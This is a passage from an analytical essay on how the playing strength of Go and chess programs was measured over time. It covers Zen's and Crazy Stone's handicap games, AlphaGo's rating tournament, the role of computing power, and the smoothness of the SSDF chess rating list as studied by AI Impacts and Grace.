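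In a secondhand account, the British Go Association wrongly describes Zen's three-stone victory of June 2013 as a win over a "top professional". Wedd lists the opponent, Takuto Ooomote, as a 9 dan on the Tygem server, with no professional rank. Excluding that game, the first three-stone win over a professional in Wedd's list is the one against Kobayashi in March 2016.

### Even games against Franz-Josef Dickhut

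Games without a handicap avoid the problem of deciding how much a handicap stone is worth. In 2014 Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had won the German championship eleven times, played Crazy Stone in a best-of-five match on KGS, with an hour each plus overtime. Crazy Stone won the first game by 1.5 points and Dickhut won the next three. In October 2015 he played Zen, which also won the first game by 1.5 points and lost the next three.

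The programs together won two of the eight games, which puts them about 0.85 of a rank below Dickhut, with a margin of error of more than one rank. His European rating was 2537 before the first match and 2547 before the second, between an average 5 dan and an average 6 dan. The programs were therefore around 4.5 dan on the European scale, close to the estimate from Zen's four-stone games. In Budapest in 2015, Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan rated 2429, beat Zen in both of their even games.

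Other players also lost first and then won, as Dickhut had. At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, five players both won and lost against MoGo under the same conditions, some of them on the small 9×9 board. Each lost the first game and won all the others, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. Wedd suggests that they learned from the first game or from talking to the other players. Most exhibitions were a single game against a new opponent, so they probably overstated the program's strength.

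### AlphaGo on DeepMind's scale

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, from 5 to 9 October 2015, the same month as Dickhut's second match. It won all five formal games and three of five informal games, in which the players had only three periods of 30 seconds each. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported the results the following January.

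AlphaGo added two large neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search, where AlphaZero later used a single network for both jobs. The policy network suggested moves and was trained on about 30 million positions from games by strong KGS players. The value network estimated the winner and was trained on 30 million positions, each from a separate game AlphaGo played against itself. For each new position in the search, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick trial game.

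Wedd's rules put Fan Hui at 6⅔ dan, only about one rank above the even point of Takemiya's four-stone game three and a half years earlier. But AlphaGo's 5 to 0 win over Fan Hui sets no upper limit on its lead. To measure AlphaGo's strength more precisely, DeepMind ran a tournament between programs at about five seconds per move and calculated their ratings with Bayeselo.

| Player | Hardware | Best KGS rank | Rating |
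|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | — | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | — | — | 2,908 (anchor) |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | — | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 CPUs | — | 1,148 |
| GNU Go | 1 CPU | 5 kyu | 431 |

The programs' ratings were anchored to Fan Hui's rating on goratings.org, a website that rates professionals. The only games connecting him to the programs were his ten against the distributed AlphaGo, with formal and informal games counted together despite their different time limits. AlphaGo won 8 to 2, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points, with a margin of roughly 270 either way. As with the 337 Swedish chess games, an error in this lead would shift every program's rating by the same amount.

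The differences among the programs are based on many more games. AlphaGo on one machine won 494 of 495 games against the others. DeepMind also gave its rivals four handicap stones. The rivals, playing Black, still had to give White the usual 7.5 points, because the value network had been trained only on games with that compensation, so the handicap was worth three free moves. It raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, or 153 to 199 per move. AlphaGo still won 77 percent of its handicap games against Crazy Stone. That adds 210 points, or about one stone, which makes AlphaGo roughly four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. The distributed version beat the single machine 77 percent of the time, which adds about one more stone.

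This conflicts with the handicap record. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with one KGS rank, so Fan Hui's lead of 1,020 points over Zen is more than four ranks, but by Wedd's rules he was less than two ranks above the level that Zen's four-stone games imply. The professionals' exhibition games may have made Zen look too strong, and games between programs may exaggerate differences, as Tomic had suspected in chess. The tournament also used Zen's commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one on KGS.

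Later ratings went far above those of any human player. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4 to 1 in March 2016 at 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, at 5,185. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* put the best human players at about 3,600.

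Nobody can convert that gap of nearly 1,600 points into stones with any confidence. Another contributor to the same thread argued that rating points and stones are not comparable, citing a match between Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method, and the professional Hajin Lee. The program beat her decisively in an even game and again when giving two stones, but at three stones it played senseless moves and lost easily.

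### How much was computing power?

Crazy Stone and Zen ran on ordinary machines in DeepMind's tournament, while the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Some commentators concluded that much of the jump in strength came from a company spending more on hardware than anyone in the field had before. The best evidence for this argument comes from DeepMind's own tests. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan Hui was rated 959 points higher still. On this reading, computing power accounted for almost four fifths of AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone, and better methods accounted for the rest, about one KGS rank.

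The single-GPU version is a poor baseline, however. A second GPU added 557 points, while going from two to four added 112 and from four to eight added 40. The first gain is so much larger that one GPU probably could not keep up with the 40 search threads that depended on it. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone. Moving from one machine to the cluster, which had 22 times as many GPUs, added 250 points, about a fifth of the cluster's lead over Crazy Stone.

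DeepMind also rated AlphaGo with parts of the program switched off. With neither network, its search dropped to 1,457 on the same 48 CPUs, well below Crazy Stone on 32. The policy network alone, choosing each move without search, reached 1,517. It won 55 percent of its games against Pachi, even though one pass through the network takes about five milliseconds and Pachi played 400,000 trial games per move.

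Nobody tested how much Crazy Stone would have gained from AlphaGo's cluster. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 points. If Crazy Stone had gained as much from each doubling between 32 and 1,202 CPUs, it would have closed about 1,050 points of the 1,211-point gap. At AlphaGo's rate of 56 points for each doubling of GPUs beyond one machine, it would have closed about 290.

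The handicap games support the lower figure. In 2008 MoGo ran on 3,200 cores and Crazy Stone on eight, yet their wins against Kim and Aoba imply almost the same strength. Splitting a search among processors wastes work, as it does in chess, whereas *ELF OpenGo* doubled the search rather than the number of processors.

Later results also support the view that the method mattered most. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, running on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, which used 48 TPUs. Zen's small team adopted neural networks too. In July 2016 Zen beat the 9-dan professional Cho Hye-Yeon with a two-stone handicap, though it lost to Chun-Hsun Chou with the same handicap. Later that year, using 44 cores and four GPUs, it won one of three even games against Chikun Cho, who had beaten Crazy Stone in 2015 while giving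 it three stones.

But these comparisons count only the computing done during a game. Training the networks for the Fan Hui match took 50 GPUs about a month. AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor after playing 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. At around 200 moves per game, that is more than a trillion simulations. Computing power was therefore essential to AlphaGo, mostly for training. The programmers of Zen and Crazy Stone could not have paid for the same training in 2015 even if they had known the method.

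### What the trend predicted

Silver and colleagues wrote that a victory like AlphaGo's was "previously believed to be at least a decade away". Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had guessed ten years in a 2014 *Wired* article. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis still describes the win over Lee Sedol as coming ten years before many experts thought possible. Hiroshi Yamashita, by contrast, extrapolated from the progress of Go programs up to 2011 and expected superhuman play in about four years.

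The handicap record supports both forecasts, depending on the years used. The smallest handicap at which a program had beaten a 9-dan professional fell from seven stones in February 2009 to four in March 2012, or about one stone a year. Extending that trend gives even games in late 2015, close to Yamashita's date and to AlphaGo's. Over the next four years, the handicap fell by only one more stone, when Zen beat Kobayashi with three. At that pace, even games against 9-dan professionals would have come in about 2026. By 2014 the record had not improved for two years, so Coulom's guess was a reasonable reading of the recent results.

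AlphaGo broke the slower trend. Its lead of about five ranks over Crazy Stone and Zen was as large as Zen's rise on KGS from 1 dan in 2009 to 6 dan in 2012. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that most of AlphaGo's components already existed. Those components had not produced a smooth series of gains in playing strength before AlphaGo.

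The programs in DeepMind's tournament were no longer the best available by the time the paper appeared, so the jump to AlphaGo was somewhat smaller than the tournament suggests. Facebook's DarkForest had used neural networks to climb two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan on KGS, and Zen briefly reached 7 dan in the week of AlphaGo's announcement. Both were still far behind AlphaGo. Other programs were improving again by late 2015, but there is no public evidence that any of them would have beaten a 9-dan professional on even terms as early as March 2016.

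## How smooth the recorded progress was

The leader of the Swedish list had 1631 points at the end of 1984 and 3573 at the end of 2020, an average gain of 54 points a year. People who call progress in computer chess steady usually rely on this series, which comes from the online table of each year's leader. But in some periods the gain was far from the average.

| Period | Gain of the leading rating | Points a year |
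|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2007 | 1,304 | 57 |
| 2007 to 2008 | 303 | 303 |
| 2008 to 2016 | 128 | 16 |
| 2016 to 2020 | 207 | 52 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 13 | 4 |

In 2008 alone, the leading rating rose by almost a sixth of the total 36-year gain. The breakdown somewhat exaggerates the contrast between periods because it divides the record at the years where the slope visibly changes.

Progress was also uneven in the 23 years to 2007. The leaders' ratings rose 196 points in the first year, and without that year the average annual gain falls from 57 points to 50. The average was 62 points a year from 1985 to 1990, 34 from 1990 to 1995, 60 from 1995 to 2000, and 40 from 2000 to 2005. Annual changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to the gain of 196, with a standard deviation of about 50, nearly as large as the average gain. The error margins of the leaders' ratings, typically about 25 points either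 way, explain only part of this variation.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts studied the table as part of a wider search for discontinuous progress. It measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate and was mainly interested in those of ten years or more. Assuming that ratings rise in a straight line, it found no jump that large between 1984 and 2018, and one of four years in 2008. It copied the data from Wikipedia and noted that it had not verified them.

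The four-year figure is easy to reproduce. At 57 points a year, a gain of 303 points would normally take 5.3 years. It took one year, so it came 4.3 years early. A straight line fitted to all the ratings up to 2007 gives nearly the same answer. The line rises by 53 points a year and reaches 3026 in 2008. Deep Rybka 3, that year's leader, was 212 points above it, or four years ahead.

A jump equal to ten years of progress would have meant gaining about 630 points in one year, enough for an expected score of 97 percent against the previous leader. The SSDF considered matches useful only up to a difference of 400 points, so it could have recognised such a jump but hardly measured its size.

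How discontinuous a year appears also depends on which earlier years set the expected rate. In 2018 the leading rating rose by 96 points, less than two years of progress at the long-run average. But from 2008 to 2017 it had risen by only 19 points a year. At that pace, 96 points is about five years of progress in one year, or four years ahead of schedule, which makes 2018 as discontinuous as 2008.

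Faster hardware contributed to the 2008 jump, and a later edition of the list allows a comparison without it. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) gives Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3071 on the old Athlon 1200, 149 points above Rybka 2.3.1 on the same computer. That is about half the published jump, but progress on the Athlon alone was also slower. The yearly leaders from 2001 to 2007 gained 206 points there, or 34 a year, so 149 points still equal 4.3 years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves 3.3 years, compared with about four when the new hardware is included.

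### Ratings restated after the cut of 2000

In 2000 the SSDF lowered the ratings on its list by 100 points, so a graph of the leaders' ratings as printed falls that year. The yearly table has no such drop, and older lists show why. Pribut reproduced the April 1995 list, and the website of Schröder's chess program Rebel reprinted the top of the 26 November 1999 list.

| Leader | Printed before the cut | Yearly table | February 2019 list |
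|---|---|---|---|
| Mephisto Amsterdam (1985, 1986) | 1926 | 1827 | 1830 |
| Mephisto Vancouver 68030 (1991) | 2234 | 2127 | 2130 |
| Mephisto Genius 2.0 (1993) | 2342 | 2235 | 2237 |
| Chess Tiger 12.0 (1999) | 2696 | 2594 | 2600 |

The four ratings in the yearly table are 99 to 107 points below those the SSDF printed before the cut. They are close to the February 2019 ratings, and all 14 programs that led the table from 1984 to 1999 are rated one to six points lower in it than in the 2019 list. Somebody therefore restated the early rows, probably by copying them from a single list published after the cut, since subtracting 100 from each printed rating would have given 2242 for Genius 2.0 instead of 2235.

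Without the restatement, the table would show the leader's rating falling from 2696 in 1999 to 2607 in 2000, a loss of 89 points instead of a gain of 13. If every rating before 2000 were 100 points higher, the average gain from 1984 to 2020 would be 51 points a year instead of 54. The SSDF had also lowered its list by 180 to 185 points between 1985 and 1989, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Adding those points back as well would raise the 1984 leader's rating to about 1910 and reduce the average gain to 46 points a year.

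The later rows must instead give the ratings that the SSDF published at the time, because Deep Rybka 3 has 3238 points in 2008, 3232 in 2009 and 3227 in 2010. The table thus combines ratings calculated in hindsight with ratings that had not yet settled. New leaders usually lose points in later editions of the list. By February 2019, Deep Rybka 3 had fallen to 3194 and Rybka 2.3.1, its predecessor in the table, to 2922, which reduced the gap between them from 303 points to 272.

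This correction does not change AI Impacts' conclusion. In the 2019 list, the leaders up to 2007 gained 56 points a year, so 272 points equal one year's normal progress plus another 3.9 years' worth. From 2008 to 2016 the leaders gained 18 points a year in the 2019 list, instead of 16.

A curve drawn from one late edition is smoother than the one the testers saw at the time, because it leaves out drops like the one in 2000 and much of the luck in first results. Ratings copied year by year can instead show declines that did not happen. The leading rating in the table fell by 22 points between 2008 and 2011, although Deep Rybka 3 remained available and had not become weaker. Grace noticed this fall in the archived lists and wrote that it made little sense as a measure of the best programs' ability.

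### What a table of yearly leaders omits

A table with one rating per year can show several steps as one. The table has Fritz 5.0 in first place at the end of 1998 and Chess Tiger 12.0, rated 134 points higher, a year later. Hiarcs 7.0 led the list in January 1999, according to Karlsson's *fritz tops the computer lists again* (ChessBase, 2002). By September the SSDF had started using faster computers, on which Fritz 5.32 and Nimzo 99 were ahead, and Chess Tiger took first place in November. In the 2019 list, Hiarcs 7.0 is only one point above Fritz 5.0, Fritz 5.32 on the faster computers is 93 points above Hiarcs, and Chess Tiger is 43 above Fritz 5.32. The year's progress came in two steps, and most of the first came from new hardware.

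Sampling once a year can also miss a peak. Shredder 7.04 made news in the summer of 2003 with 2810 points, but the table lists 2791 for the end of that year.

The record of top ratings is smoother than the history of any one program, because a big improvement to a program that was behind may barely change the top rating. In early 2003, Shredder 7.0 was 82 points above Shredder 6.0 on the same computer, according to ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings*. Shredder 7.0 took first place from Deep Fritz 7, but in the 2019 list it and Deep Fritz 7 are only 2 points apart on the SSDF's fastest computer of the time.

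Delays in testing can make gains appear in the list later than they occurred. Komodo 11.01 led the table at the end of 2017, the year AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8. The SSDF later rated Stockfish 8 about 35 points above Komodo 11.01 on the same computer. If the SSDF had finished testing Stockfish 8 by December 2017, more than a third of the 96-point rise of 2018 would have come a year earlier.

Some of the strongest programs were never on the SSDF list. Grace described Houdini as the top-rated chess program in 2013, but it is not among the list's 377 entries of February 2019. Its absence probably helped Rybka stay in first place until 2012, but it cannot explain the whole plateau, since in Grace's figures from CCRL the best engine of 2013 was only about 50 points above Rybka 4.1 on the same number of processors. The TASC R30, which the SSDF could not borrow in 1995, was added later. In 2019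 it had 2273 points, 36 more than the leader of 1993.

Including Deep Blue would have made the largest difference. In 1997 it scored 58 percent against Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800, which implies a rating near 2860. The leader at the end of 1996 had 2337 points, so an entry for Deep Blue would have added more than 500 points in one year, or about eight years of progress beyond the normal gain. No program in the table would then have passed it until Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006. A six-game match has an error margin of about 280 points either way if draws are ignored, so the jump could have been far smaller, or worth well over ten years of progress.

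A list that included Deep Blue should also include its predecessors, such as Deep Thought, which would have raised the ratings for earlier years and reduced the jump. Special machines were already ahead before the Swedish list began. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at about 2000 points, probably on the American scale. Subtracting 180 points to convert from that scale and 100 to match the cut made in the year 2000 leaves about 1720, still more than the Swedish leader had in 1984. The yearly table therefore records programs that hobbyists could buy or download and run at home, and shows little about how smoothly the strongest chess machines improved.

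### Grace's survey and later charts

The best-known summary of the chess record is Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to know how quickly software might improve if machines did the programming, so she collected data on six fields, including game playing (chess and Go) and factoring large numbers. She called the report a collection of first glances and warned that fields with good benchmarks may improve faster than those that are harder to measure.

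For chess she found gains of about 50 points a year over four decades, "smooth on the scale of years since the 1960s, except for the past five". The exception was the jump of 2008 and the plateau after it. For 1985 to 2007 she used the yearly table that AI Impacts later used. For the earlier period she used L. Stephen Coles's 1994 estimate of roughly 40 points a year since 1960 and a collection of ratings by Luke Muehlhauser. Most of Muehlhauser's ratings from 2000 onwards also come from the Swedish table, so the two series are not independent for those years.

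After the plateau, the leading rating rose by another 332 points from 2013 to 2020, or 47 a year. Grace had looked for a burst of progress from open-source engines, whose programmers share their code, and found none by 2013. Stockfish, which is open source, led the table in four of the eight years from 2013 to 2020, but the leading rating still rose no faster over that period than it had before 2008.

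AI Impacts repeated Grace's summary, including the figure of 50 points a year, on its wiki. Another widely accessible version is Our World in Data's chart *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers*, which covers 1985 to 2023. Its compilers read the ratings up to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video based on SSDF data, and took the last four years from archived copies of the SSDF list. They say the older data were not available in any other format, although Grace had plotted the yearly table in 2013 and Sandin and Haworth published all 377 ratings in 2019.

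The join in 2020 probably distorts the curve little, because the data on both sides come from the SSDF. It is unclear whether the video used restated ratings for the years before 2000, but its rating for 1999 would show this. If that rating is near 2594, the early ratings are on the same scale as the later ones. If it is near 2696, the curve shows the 2000 cut in ratings as a loss of strength.

The chart's title is also too broad, since the SSDF tested neither Deep Blue nor Houdini. In July 2026 the page still announced an update for the following month, though the latest known SSDF list is from December 2023.

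### Smooth on which scale?

Chess progress can be measured in rating points, positions examined or moves looked ahead. Grace explained that doubling a program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines and raises its rating by a roughly constant amount, while the number of moves it looks ahead grows logarithmically with speed. Progress can therefore slow in one unit while it speeds up in another.

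Ratings in the table rose almost linearly for the first 23 years, by 57 points a year. Over the same period, computing power in chess grew about 1,600-fold, based on the 38 percent annual growth that Thompson and colleagues estimated. Progress measured in odds was exponential, because a 57-point gain multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 1.39. For forecasting whether self-improving software would speed up, Grace thought the best unit of progress was probably the one used to measure the effort put in.

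Spectators care instead about how a program would score against the best human player. The next table converts the rating of each year's leading program into an expected score against a 2800-rated player, roughly the world champion's level.

| Year | Leading rating | Gain in six years | Expected score against 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | — | 0.1% |
| 1990 | 2138 | 507 | 2.2% |
| 1996 | 2337 | 199 | 6.5% |
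| 2002 | 2759 | 422 | 44% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 479 | 93% |
| 2014 | 3295 | 57 | 95% |
| 2020 | 3573 | 278 | 99% |

The expected score hardly moved for 12 years, rose from 6.5 to 93 percent in the next 12, and then levelled off. The same ratings imply that someone who followed only matches against champions would have seen a sudden change. If the gaps on the Swedish list were somewhat too wide, the rise would still be steep but would take longer.

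A steadily rising rating list can predict when machines will overtake the human champion only if its level matches the human scale. In December 1999 the forum contributor Graham Laight asked whether Chess Tiger's rating of 2696 could be right, since only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. Hyatt replied that the two kinds of rating had nothing to do with each other, and that monkeys who played only other monkeys could easily have ratings over 2800. At 57 points a year, Chess Tiger's printed rating implied that a program would reach 2800 in late 2001. After the cut in ratings, the same calculation gave the middle of 2003. Kasparov was still drawing his matches against programs then, and Kramnik did not lose to Deep Fritz until the end of 2006. A 100-point error in the level moves the forecast by nearly two years, and the smoothness of the line does not show whether the level is right.

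For Kasparov's defeat in 1997, the list gave no warning at all. Its leader that year had 2418 points, nearly 400 below him.

### Go beside chess

Grace's summary for Go resembles her summary for chess. Programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and faster hardware could account for around half of that. Her evidence for the early years is thin, as most programs had no ranks before they joined KGS. The Ing Foundation's matches suggest that programs improved by a little under one stone a year, in large steps. In one year the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13, and during another three years it did not fall at all. The prizes came in steps of two stones, so the matches could not have recorded smoother progress.

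Ranks on KGS also rose unevenly. They went from 1 dan in 2009 to 8 dan in 2016, an average of one rank a year, but five of the seven ranks came by March 2012, none came in nearly four years after that, and the last two came in the first half of 2016.

If one rank is worth about 226 rating points, as the KGS formula implies for strong amateurs, Go programs improved about four times as fast as chess programs. If a rank is worth 100 points, the European convention, they improved twice as fast. They still caught up with the best humans about ten years later than chess programs did, because they started much further behind. In 1994 a leading Go program was probably no better than 10 kyu, which is 18 ranks, or at least 1,800 points, below an amateur 9 dan. The leading chess program of 1993 was only 565 points below 2800.

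Grace later estimated that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play, which she dated to 2017. That May, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By October, DeepMind had a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. That score implies a lead of 363 rating points, more than the Swedish list's jump in 2008, although games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate such gaps.

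AI Impacts' method measures a jump in years of earlier progress, so its results for Go depend heavily on which earlier years are chosen. At one rank a year, AlphaGo's lead of about five ranks over its rivals equals five years of progress, well short of ten. But the best rank on KGS did not change from 2012 to 2015, and measured against those years any gain would count as infinitely many years of progress. The same problem arises in chess in 2013, when Komodo 5.1 raised the leading rating by 20 points after four years in which that rating had fallen by 17.
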